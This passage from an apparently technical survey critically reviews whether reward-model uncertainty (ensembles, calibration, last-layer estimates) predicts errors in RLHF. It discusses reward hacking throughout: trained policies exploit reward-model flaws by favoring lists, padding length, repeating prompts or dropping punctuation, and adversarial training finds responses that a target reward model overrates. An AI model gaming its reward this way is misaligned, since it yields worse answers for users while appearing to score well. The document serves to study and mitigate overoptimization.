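| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.866 | 0.609 | 1.345 | 3.44 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.881 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 1.29 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.985 | 0.794 | 0.383 | 1.86 |

UARM had the highest R² and the lowest error on all three datasets. The best R² values among the other methods, including those not in the table, were 0.527, 0.955 and 0.770, so UARM's lead on HelpSteer was small.

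The last column shows that the methods kept very different halves. The ratings in UARM's half of UltraFeedback varied about half as much as those in a random half, which made them easier to predict. If UARM's half had the same R² as the random half, its mean squared error would have been 0.81, compared with 1.48 for the random half. The further drop from 0.81 to 0.38 is a real improvement relative to the spread of the ratings.

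This makes R² a poor way to compare methods. On UltraFeedback, the deep ensemble cut the mean squared error by 68% compared with a random half, and UARM cut it by 74%, so the two are almost equally useful for keeping the items with the smallest errors. Their R² values are much further apart because the ensemble chose ratings with less variance, which lowers R² for a given error. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, UARM was far ahead, with an error of 0.013 compared with 0.110 for the ensemble and 0.173 for a random half.

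Standard split conformal prediction adds the same amount above and below every prediction, so all its intervals have the same width and cannot be used to choose which items to keep. Yet the split conformal row has a higher R² than a random half on every dataset, by 0.016 to 0.046. The gain must have another source, such as a differently trained predictor, the order in which the software lists tied items, or a variant with intervals of varying width. The ensemble's gains in R² are only 0.031 to 0.069, so a large part of them could have the same cause. Dropout has a lower R² than split conformal on all three datasets, although its errors are also much lower.

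UARM's gains of 0.135 to 0.231 are too large to dismiss this way, but part of them may come from better predictions overall. Each method has its own predictor, and a predictor that is better on every item is also better on the half it keeps. Comparing each method's error on its chosen half with its error on the full test set would separate this effect from that of choosing the half well. The results on PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that many of its items are very easy. UARM's mean absolute error there was 0.016 and its mean squared error 0.013, which would result from predicting 98% of ratings exactly and missing the other 2% by about 0.8.

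The paper's coverage theorems don't show whether the widths are informative. One guarantees that the intervals contain about 90% of ratings on average, but constant-width intervals have the same guarantee. A stronger theorem applies to individual responses, but it assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones.

It is also unclear how far these results carry over to preference pairs. If a model rates both responses one point too high, it makes two large errors but gets the margin between them right. If it rates one response 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low, the errors are small but can reverse the ranking of a close pair. A test on pairs would need to check whether the model's uncertainty predicts errors in the margin.

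The abstract also claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in the reward, and improves alignment compared with standard training. The experiments don't support this claim, because they test only predictions of existing ratings and include no reinforcement learning runs. The researchers leave online training to future work. The paper's example with four responses illustrates how UARM's weights could help, but isn't evidence that they do. In the example, a long, padded answer receives a reward of 20, which pushes a good answer with a reward of 8 below the group average.

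### Accuracy below a threshold

In 2024, Lou and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs, using reward models with 8 billion parameters that they trained on HelpSteer2 ratings. For their single model, URM, the uncertainty is the sum of the variances it predicts for the rated qualities. For their ensemble of three models, URME, it is the largest gap between any two members' rewards for a response. Using 2,000 held-out prompts, they discarded any response whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold and measured how often the models ranked the remaining pairs correctly. Stricter thresholds gave higher accuracy for both URM and URME.

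Training on ratings gives these models an advantage over ordinary ensembles because ratings fix the zero point of the reward. A gap between two models' rewards therefore can't come from the arbitrary constants that the Bradley-Terry loss allows. URM's variance should also track error, because the likelihood that training maximizes is highest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error of the predicted mean on similar responses.

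The researchers found that this depends on the training loss. In another version, they drew a random rating from the predicted distribution and minimized its squared distance from the true rating. The expected loss is then

(predicted mean − rating)² + predicted variance

so a larger variance always makes the loss worse, whatever the rating. In practice, the predicted spread became very small, around 0.01. This version scored higher on RewardBench (92.9 against 91.7 from one starting model, and 89.9 against 87.6 from another), but Lou and colleagues used the maximum likelihood version for their uncertainty tests. Their best accuracy and their evidence about uncertainty therefore come from different models.

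The threshold test does not show whether the variance helps predict errors beyond what the margin already predicts. On a five-point scale, ratings near either end have less room to vary, so a pair with one excellent and one terrible response tends to have low variances and a large margin. A filter that removed pairs with small margins might have kept many of the same pairs. Thresholds for URM and URME are also in different units, so comparing the two requires plotting accuracy against the share of pairs kept.

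Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, report coverage, the share of pairs kept. Their reward model turns random noise into a reward in several steps, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this with new noise produces a distribution of rewards. Keeping only the least uncertain 70% of pairs raised accuracy from 80.80% to 88.11% on the helpfulness pairs of the benchmark RMB and from 73.97% to 78.52% on its harmlessness pairs. The average gain on PPE Correctness, another benchmark, was 2.81 points.

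These figures also give the accuracy on the pairs they discarded:

| RMB pairs | Error rate, all pairs | Error rate, kept 70% | Error rate, discarded 30% | Share of all errors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 19.2% | 11.9% | 36% | 57% |
| Harmlessness | 26.0% | 21.5% | 37% | 42% |

The uncertainty filter discarded more than the 30% of errors that a random filter would have, so uncertainty helped somewhat to identify errors. But nearly two-thirds of the discarded rankings were correct.

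Confidence alone might produce gains of about this size. For the ideal reward model with uniform confidence, keeping the 70% of pairs it is most confident about cuts the error rate by 30%. Wang and colleagues' filter cuts it by 38% for helpfulness and 17% for harmlessness. Showing that the shape of the reward distribution helps would require their filter to beat one that discards the pairs with the smallest difference in average reward.

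When the model learns only from preference pairs, the spread may also be wide for mediocre responses, even if every annotator agrees on every pair. During training, the preferred response in each pair has a target reward of 0.5 and the other has a target of −0.5. A mediocre response will win against bad responses and lose to good ones, so the model could learn a distribution with two peaks for it.

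In a recent test, a language model's confidence alone predicted its errors in picking the better of two responses. *CAMEL* (2026) plots the accuracy of Qwen3-14B against its confidence on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs. The model's wrong choices are concentrated at low confidence, while its correct choices extend much further into high confidence.

### Higher uncertainty on unfamiliar or mislabeled data

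Another test checks whether average uncertainty rises on data that should be difficult. Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, as unfamiliar data and compared them with examples from HelpSteer2. URM predicted larger variances on the multiplication problems, and the models in URME disagreed more.

This is weak evidence about errors. The HelpSteer2 examples came from the training set and had consistent scores, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar content from the effect of using new data instead of training data. Held-out HelpSteer2 examples would have been a better comparison. The test also doesn't check whether the rewards for the multiplication problems were wrong. All three answers printed in the paper are correct, so high rewards for them would have been right, however uncertain the reward model was.

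*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* simulates label noise by reversing some preferences in the training data, and epistemic uncertainty by using unfamiliar data. It averages the uncertainty over all the responses in a dataset to check whether the model's uncertainty reflects each problem. If the reversed pairs are a random share of the data, the true preference probabilities all move towards 0.5 but keep their order. For example, reversing 20% of the labels changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.56 and 0.74. A model could reflect this noise by raising its uncertainty equally for every response, which would be useless for finding errors.

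Both designs can reveal a method that fails completely, because uncertainty that doesn't respond to such large changes probably won't respond to smaller ones either. But success on either design shows only that uncertainty differs between datasets, and a filter has to find the wrong rankings within a single dataset.

### Training with the uncertain rewards removed

Lou and colleagues also tested whether filtering improves the language models trained with URM. In one experiment, a language model wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, URM ranked them, and the language model learned from the resulting pairs. They repeated this for several rounds. The model performed poorly when trained on all the pairs, and sometimes got worse during training. When trained on only the half with lower uncertainty, it did better than a model trained with the reward model recommended for that setup.

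A second experiment used reinforcement learning with a penalty on responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained model beat the starting model in 60.2% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave higher win rates, and 50 gave the highest.

These results are encouraging, but the first experiment did not include training on a random half of the pairs or on the half with the largest margins. Training on fewer pairs could alone have prevented some of the decline, and selecting pairs by margin could also have picked out the cleaner ones. In the second experiment, the penalty also discourages responses unlike the training data, which could help even if uncertainty did not predict errors among ordinary responses.

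### Verifiers that check individual steps

Some reward models judge each step of a solution instead of comparing two responses. A mathematical step is usually either correct or not, so its label is less noisy than most preference labels, and the best achievable error detection should be better.

*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a 72-billion-parameter language model could find errors in 1,152 steps from solutions to 150 competition problems. Human annotators had marked 129 of the steps as wrong. For each step, the model gave one verdict at a low sampling temperature, which makes its output less random, then reasoned through the step ten more times at a high temperature, giving a verdict each time. The paper's uncertainty measure, CoT entropy, averages the probabilities from these ten verdicts and takes the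 entropy of the result.

The other measures in the table use the entropy of the generated text, the model's own estimate that its verdict is true, or how much the ten explanations differ in meaning according to a separate language model (MiniLM or NV-Embed):

| Uncertainty measure | Error-detection AUROC | Area under the F1 curve |
|---|---|---|
| CoT entropy | 0.680 | 0.348 |
| Difference in meaning, MiniLM | 0.661 | 0.304 |
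| Difference in meaning, NV-Embed | 0.616 | 0.330 |
| Random | 0.521 | 0.279 |
| Entropy of the text | 0.408 | 0.265 |
| Model's own estimate | 0.329 | 0.302 |

CoT entropy performed best, but its lead over the MiniLM measure was smaller than that measure's standard deviation across five runs (0.029). Two measures, including the model's own estimate, did worse than chance. Reversing the estimate's ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.671, so it was almost as informative as CoT entropy, but in the wrong direction. Filtering by it without checking this would have kept wrong verdicts more often than right ones.

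With only two possible verdicts, ranking the steps by entropy is equivalent to ranking them by the confidence of the averaged prediction. The result therefore supports averaging over several lines of reasoning, but it doesn't show that disagreement between them adds information beyond the confidence of their average.

A much simpler measure, which treats every report of an error as uncertain and every other verdict as certain, would have beaten all of these. The model's verdicts were right on 78.6% of steps, but would have been right on 88.8% if it had never reported an error. About 247 verdicts were wrong. At most 129 of those could be errors that the model missed, so at least 118 were false alarms. The simpler measure would therefore flag at least 118 of the 247 wrong verdicts, or 48%. If the model never caught a real error, the measure would flag none of the correct verdicts, and its AUROC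 would be (1 + 0.48)/2 = 0.74. If the model caught some, the AUROC would be higher, because with the same total number of wrong verdicts, each error caught implies one more false alarm.

An AUROC of 0.680 is therefore not evidence that the entropy adds information beyond the verdict. A better test would measure the AUROC separately for steps the model classified as wrong and steps it classified as correct.

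The F1 scores in the last column of the table raise another problem, because the model's own estimate does better than random on them even though its AUROC is far below 0.5. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports. Ye and colleagues calculate it on the least uncertain steps, at coverages from 30% to 100%. F1 ignores steps that the model correctly accepts, so a filter can raise it by keeping more of the steps with real errors, even if it removes fewer wrong verdicts.

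*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) handles the problem of constant widths better than the overlapping intervals do. Its reward model, BetaPRM, estimates the probability μ that a step is correct and a concentration κ, which is higher when that estimate is more reliable. The score for the step is

μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ = 0.8, a step scores 0.70 if κ is 3 and 0.75 if κ is 15. The researchers test the scores on VisualProcessBench, a set of step-by-step solutions to problems with images. They classify a step as correct if its score is above a threshold, which they tune separately for each model.

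If κ were the same for every step, the adjusted scores would rank steps in the same order as μ, except when μ was close to zero, and tuning the threshold would cancel nearly all of the adjustment. Any improvement over μ alone would therefore have to come from differences in κ between steps. Measuring that improvement requires comparing the same trained model with and without the adjustment, because the baseline, a standard reward model, is trained differently, and BetaPRM could beat it just by estimating μ more accurately.

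## Tests on prompts and responses unlike the training data

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning select responses that the reward model scores highly, so they favor responses it overrates. Because the responses in an ordinary held-out set were not chosen this way, uncertainty that predicts errors on held-out pairs may not predict errors on the selected responses.

This can happen even when the responses are familiar. Suppose the quality of the responses to a prompt and the errors in their rewards are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winners of best-of-64 sampling then have an average error of about 1.7, half of their average reward of 3.3. Every response has the same error variance, so even a perfect estimate of that variance could not distinguish the winners from the other responses.

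Reinforcement learning can also push responses outside the range of the training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models trained on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated on similar data. The paper treats this calibration as reliable only within the range of scores it checked, and reports significant failures as training pushed towards much higher scores. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared reference summaries with summaries from a series of policies (the language models being trained), each optimized harder against the reward model than the last. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with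 human preferences.

More data can fix some of these errors. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers kept collecting labels on the policy's new outputs and retraining the reward model. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. Part of the error was therefore epistemic, the kind that ensemble disagreement is supposed to reveal.

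### Noticing unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors

Uncertainty could help with unfamiliar inputs by being higher on them than on familiar ones, or by being higher on the unfamiliar inputs that the reward model misjudges. A measure that gives every English pair an uncertainty of 1 and every French pair an uncertainty of 2 separates the languages perfectly, but its error-detection AUROC among the French pairs is 0.5. If a trained policy's responses are all unfamiliar, a filter based on this measure would keep all of them or none.

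LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a public reward model on human comparisons of summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table averages the three languages. Its fourth column adds the calibration error to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin:

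| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Implied average confidence | AUROC for detecting the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% | |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% | 0.77 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than translating the prompts did (6.6 points versus 2), but it lowered confidence less (about 1 point versus nearly 6).

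LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a small share of the words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, the drop in confidence caught up with the drop in accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. This improvement is not very impressive, because a model can be calibrated on pairs of random text simply by giving each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The researchers also warn that the original labels may no longer apply to the altered text.

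The last column of the table comes from a separate measure, the energy score, which is supposed to be higher for unfamiliar pairs:

energy = −ln(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Rewards of 1 and 0 give an energy of −1.3, while rewards of 5 and 4, which have the same margin, give −5.3. The energy score therefore depends on an additive constant that the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. It also falls as rewards rise, so responses from a policy trained to earn high rewards would score as especially familiar. This makes the score badly suited to detecting reward hacking, though it might detect a bad translation.

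*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* compares average uncertainty on chat data with that on five unfamiliar datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The paper's method gave higher uncertainty on all five than on the chat data, while an ensemble of five reward models gave about the same uncertainty on the chat data and the unfamiliar datasets. If the researchers did not remove arbitrary offsets between the five models' scores, those offsets could have hidden a difference in the ensemble's uncertainty.

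The rise for the paper's own method is also hard to interpret. The method defines uncertainty as the average overlap between one response's reward distribution and those of other responses in the dataset. If two distributions have the same standard deviation, their overlap rises from 0.14 to 0.88 as the distance between their means shrinks from four standard deviations to one. A dataset whose responses all merit similar rewards would therefore produce high uncertainty even if the model scored every response correctly. Like Lou and colleagues' multiplication test, the experiment does not check which responses the model scored incorrectly.

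*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranks errors on inputs like and unlike the training data. It tested models that predict what will happen after an action, not reward models. Disagreement among five such models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error under the task's usual behavior and 0.03 under random behavior. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the link weakened as either moved further from the training data. Reward models may behave differently.

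### Ensembles under selection and training

The 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues is still the most thorough one of reward model ensembles under this kind of shift. For each task and model size (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they took five T5 language models that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuned each five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models. They tested Reddit summaries, assistant replies, and news summaries that had to be consistent with the source article.

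On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For the first two tasks, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the models agreed, though Eisenstein and colleagues describe such models as agreeing. Two models that are each right on 71% of pairs could still rank up to 58% of the pairs differently if they made their errors on different pairs.

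The researchers next let one reward model choose the best of n summaries and had the others score its choice. The table shows the results for the largest models. The first gain is the increase in reward over a single random summary, according to the model that chose. The next two columns show how much of that gain the other models confirmed:

| Summaries to choose from | Gain, according to the model that chose | Confirmed by models with the same pretraining | Confirmed by models with different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
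|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 90% | 76% | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 89% | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 89% | 76% | 43% | 26% |

Models with different pretraining confirmed less of the gain, so they share fewer errors, as Gleave and Irving suspected.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the gap to distribution shift, but it looks more like an effect of selection. If two models' rewards are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.76, choosing the best of n summaries by the first model's reward will raise the second's by 76% as much, at any n. The two models will also prefer the same summary in 77% of pairs, close to the 78% observed. Their existing disagreement is therefore enough to explain the gap, even if it did not grow on the winning summaries.

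Reinforcement learning gives better evidence of distribution shift. During training on Reddit summaries, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining. Part of this fall may have occurred because training made the five summaries more alike in quality, which would make their ranking depend more on each model's own errors even if those errors had not grown.

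Ensembles chose better summaries than single reward models, as judged by a larger reward model. With the largest models tested, the larger model preferred the chosen summary, the best of 64, to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90.0% with five that differed in pretraining. Ensembles also reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, cutting the penalty for moving away from the starting policy to a quarter of its strength lowered the average reward given by the larger model from 1.43 to −0.35 for a single reward model, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 for the ensemble with different pretraining.

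These gains come from averaging and don't show that disagreement predicts errors. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' rewards from their mean should help if disagreement is higher on overrated responses. In best-of-n sampling, this subtraction lowered the win rate in nine of the twelve combinations of task, size and ensemble type, including all six for the assistant task. For ensembles of the largest models with different pretraining, the win rate fell from 90.0% to 89.5% on summaries and from 81.6% to 79.7% on assistant replies.

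Both judges were models rather than people. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. When the researchers used a separately trained language model as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Errors that every member makes

Some reward hacking persisted even with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. On the assistant task, about 50% of the trained policy's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful.

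Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. Ensemble disagreement then stays low, and Afrin and Shihab show that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. In one example, every model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the user's question.

It is less clear whether favoring lists is an error. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models were built on different pretrained models but trained on the same preference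 data.

The models preferred the version with more structure, such as a list, 89.5% of the time, but people tended to prefer it too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. With vague or jargon-filled responses, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, so these are better examples of errors. Across all five features, which also included length and flattery, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time.

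These are averages over the four models, so they don't show how often all four were wrong about the same pair. But a common cause is plausible. In a sample of the training data where only one response contained jargon, annotators had preferred that response 54.4% of the time, and every model trained on the data could learn this slight preference. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version was worse, the conflict rate fell to 32.5%. The errors that the added data removed were therefore epistemic. An ensemble trained on the original data could still have missed them, because all its members would have lacked the same examples.

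### Reworded and adversarial responses

Much smaller changes can also cause errors. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. The accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat pairs and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning pairs.

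In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. If every member of an ensemble had learned to prefer boxes, they could all have made the same errors.

Some changes pushed accuracy below 50%. A reward model cannot be calibrated on such pairs, because its confidence in the response it ranks higher is never below 50%. If accuracy is 40%, average confidence is at least 10 points too high.

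Both benchmarks count wrong rankings but do not test whether uncertainty rose with them. Researchers could easily add this test by recording confidence and disagreement before and after each change, then checking whether confidence fell and disagreement rose most on the pairs whose ranking became wrong.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between two reward models to search for errors. They trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each response, then compared samples of these responses with ordinary ones. The annotators agreed that the target had preferred the worse response in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion,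 and 79% for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model rewarded responses that just repeated the prompt, and the larger Nemotron model rewarded text without punctuation.

Disagreement between two models can evidently help find real errors, but a large gap between their scores was not enough by itself. The attack gave far more weight to the second model's low score than to the target's high one. In a simulation that treated a third reward model's scores as the true quality, 93% of attacks produced a response that the target scored above average and the third model scored about two standard deviations or more below average. The share fell to 16% when the researchers weighted the two models equally, so that the attack just widened the gap.

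In the same simulation, disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with true quality on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is informative about quality mainly when it is high. A reward model can misjudge an excellent response as badly as a terrible one, so a correlation near zero with quality doesn't rule out a strong link with error.

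The adversarial figure comes closer to testing error, because the target model's rewards were high throughout, so worse responses were also more overrated. But when the target's rewards hardly vary, disagreement depends mostly on how low the second model's rewards are. The correlation of −0.70 may therefore mean only that a second reward model still gives low rewards to bad responses written to get high rewards from the first. This check is useful, but it would stop working if a policy were trained against both models. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so the errors were mostly specific to one model. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss responses that all the models overrate.

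### Human labels on a trained policy's outputs

To show that a reward model makes confident errors on a trained policy's outputs, researchers would need people to compare pairs of responses the policy wrote to the same prompt, because those comparisons guide further training. They would record the reward model's confidence and the ensemble's disagreement for each pair, and do the same for pairs from the starting policy. If 10% of the rankings with a confidence near 0.9 are wrong for the starting policy and 20% are wrong for the trained one, errors have become more common at the same confidence. Detecting a rise of that size reliably takes about 200 pairs from each policy with a confidence near 0.9. If disagreement is no higher on the wrong rankings than on the right ones, it doesn't help identify the errors either.

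Several studies have collected part of this evidence. The summary comparisons from 2020 come closest, because they compare human preferences with the reward model's predictions for increasingly optimized policies. They clearly show overconfidence, but only as an average for each policy. They also compare each policy's summaries only with reference summaries and include no separate measure of uncertainty. Bukharin and colleagues had people judge about 50 responses for each of three reward models, taken from policies trained well past their best point. People preferred the response with the lower reward in 18% to 24% of cases, but the paper does not report how confident the reward models were about those pairs.

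In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration throughout reinforcement learning, on 25,600 answers to mathematics problems. Their judge, built by their own company, outputs the probability that an answer is correct. Its calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that read its probabilities directly from the same underlying language model. But when they trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. They say that nobody had previously measured whether a reward stays calibrated on a policy's outputs as they change during reinforcement learning.

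Their labels came from an answer key, which most tasks that need a reward model don't have. None of these studies combines human labels on pairs of a trained policy's own responses with a recorded uncertainty for each pair, so we don't yet know how well uncertainty predicts human-judged errors on such pairs.

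## Trials that put the uncertainty to use

Many papers support their uncertainty estimates indirectly. They build a system that uses the uncertainty, show that it produces better responses, and take this as evidence that the uncertainty identified unreliable rewards. The inference holds only if the same system does worse without the uncertainty, but the systems compared often differ in other ways too.

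### An ensemble's average and its disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested penalties on disagreement in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. A public reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, stood in for the true reward. It labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined the five rewards in three ways:

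- their average
- the lowest of the five, which for normally distributed rewards is typically 1.16 standard deviations below the average
- their average minus half their variance.

The table shows how often the resulting responses had a higher true reward than responses optimized against a single member of the ensemble. Best-of-n sampling chose from 12,500 responses to each prompt.

| Use | Size of each reward model | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance | Gain from subtracting the variance |
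|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 3.6 |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 0.4 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44 million | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% | 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% | 6.9 |

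Only the last column is relevant to whether disagreement predicts error. In best-of-n sampling, most of the improvement over a single reward model came from averaging. The paper reports an improvement of about 75% in the true reward, but that figure applies to all three methods, including plain averaging, so it isn't evidence about disagreement. With 44 million parameters, the plain average overoptimized, meaning that beyond some point, choosing from more responses lowered the true reward. The two cautious methods avoided this, but at 12,500 responses all three had almost the same win rate.

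The gains in reinforcement learning are larger. At 44 million parameters, the researchers used the KL penalty (which discourages moving away from the starting policy) that worked best for each method. The plain average needed a penalty ten times as strong as the others and was still 2.8 points behind. This is the study's best evidence that using disagreement helped, although each setting had only one ensemble.

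Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtracting the standard deviation usually lowered win rates in best-of-n sampling. They chose from at most 64 responses, so they were less likely to select ones that the reward model had overrated. Label noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because the variance penalty gained 2.3 points in best-of-n sampling at 44 million parameters when no labels were reversed, compared with 0.4 points when some were.

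Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With reversed labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the plain average, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy responded to the penalty, but this does not show that variance predicts error, because a penalty on length would also shorten responses whether or not length was related to error.

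Validation loss was a poor predictor of how a reward model would behave under optimization. Among five reward models trained without reversed labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. Their losses differed only slightly, so a larger difference might still predict overoptimization.

### How a gain can arise without a link

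Averaging can improve a system without using disagreement at all, and so can weaker optimization. If a policy gets worse when it is optimized too far against a flawed reward, anything that limits the optimization can help, including a stronger KL penalty, earlier stopping or random noise in the rewards.

A penalty can also help by lowering extreme rewards. Suppose five reward models differ only in scale: each one's reward is the average reward multiplied by its own factor, and the factors have a standard deviation of 0.2. A response with an average reward of 2 then has a variance of 0.16, and one with an average reward of 10 has a variance of 4. Subtracting half the variance lowers the rewards to 1.92 and 8. The disagreement contains no information beyond the average reward, but the policy now gains 6.08 instead of 8 by moving from the first response to the second. If high rewards tend to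 be exaggerated, that could improve the policy.

Best-of-n sampling is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses only the order of the rewards, which hasn't changed in this example. It also involves no training that could be slowed down. The small gains in the top half of the table are therefore easier to interpret than the larger ones in the bottom half.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

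*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a single reward model and calculates the uncertainty of a response as √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is the last-layer representation of the prompt and response, and M is built from the representations of all the training responses. The uncertainty is large when few training responses resemble the new one.

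This differs from the Bayesian last layer in *RewardUQ*, which accumulates the differences between the two responses in each pair. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so preference labels provide no information about its effect on the reward. Under M, the feature still counts as well covered.

The paper proves that the uncertainty, up to a multiplier and an added constant, bounds the gap between the learned and true rewards for infinitely wide networks. A bound still allows large uncertainty where the error is small, so the researchers also measured the relationship directly. A reward model with 13 billion parameters provided the true rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels, 30% of which they had randomly corrupted, and then trained a policy against it for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty. Every ten steps, they recorded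 the uncertainty of the policy's responses and the gap between the two rewards. The correlations were very high for two of the three measures:

| Uncertainty measure | Assistant replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

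The error on a single response depends so much on chance that correlations of 0.98 more likely describe averages over many responses. Averages can be closely related even when the individual values are not. Suppose that the average uncertainty and the average gap both rise steadily during training, each by two standard deviations of its spread within a step. Suppose also that the two are unrelated among responses from the same step. Their correlation would be 0.25 across all individual responses but 0.99 across averages of 200 responses.

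The result is good evidence that last-layer uncertainty can help detect when a policy has shifted toward responses whose rewards are inflated. It doesn't show that the uncertainty can identify which of the policy's current responses are overrated, and a penalty on individual responses depends on that. Even detecting the shift can fail. On summaries, the smaller ensemble's disagreement tended to decrease as the gap grew, and adding two more members did not make it rise consistently.

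Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained policies with reward models that had learned from human preferences. One method subtracts the last-layer uncertainty from each response's reward. Their main method, AdvPO, instead considers all the last-layer weights that are plausible given the training data and uses the ones least favorable to the policy's average response. It measures that average against a set of reference responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset, which also pull the policy towards them. GPT-4 compared the outputs on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts, and three people decided the cases where its verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points:

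| Comparison | What differs | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against standard training | Uncertainty | 6.5 | 20 |
| AdvPO, against standard training | Uncertainty and reference responses | 11 | 57 |
| AdvPO, against standard training with reference responses | Uncertainty | 10.5 | 16 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | Reference responses | 6 | 57 |

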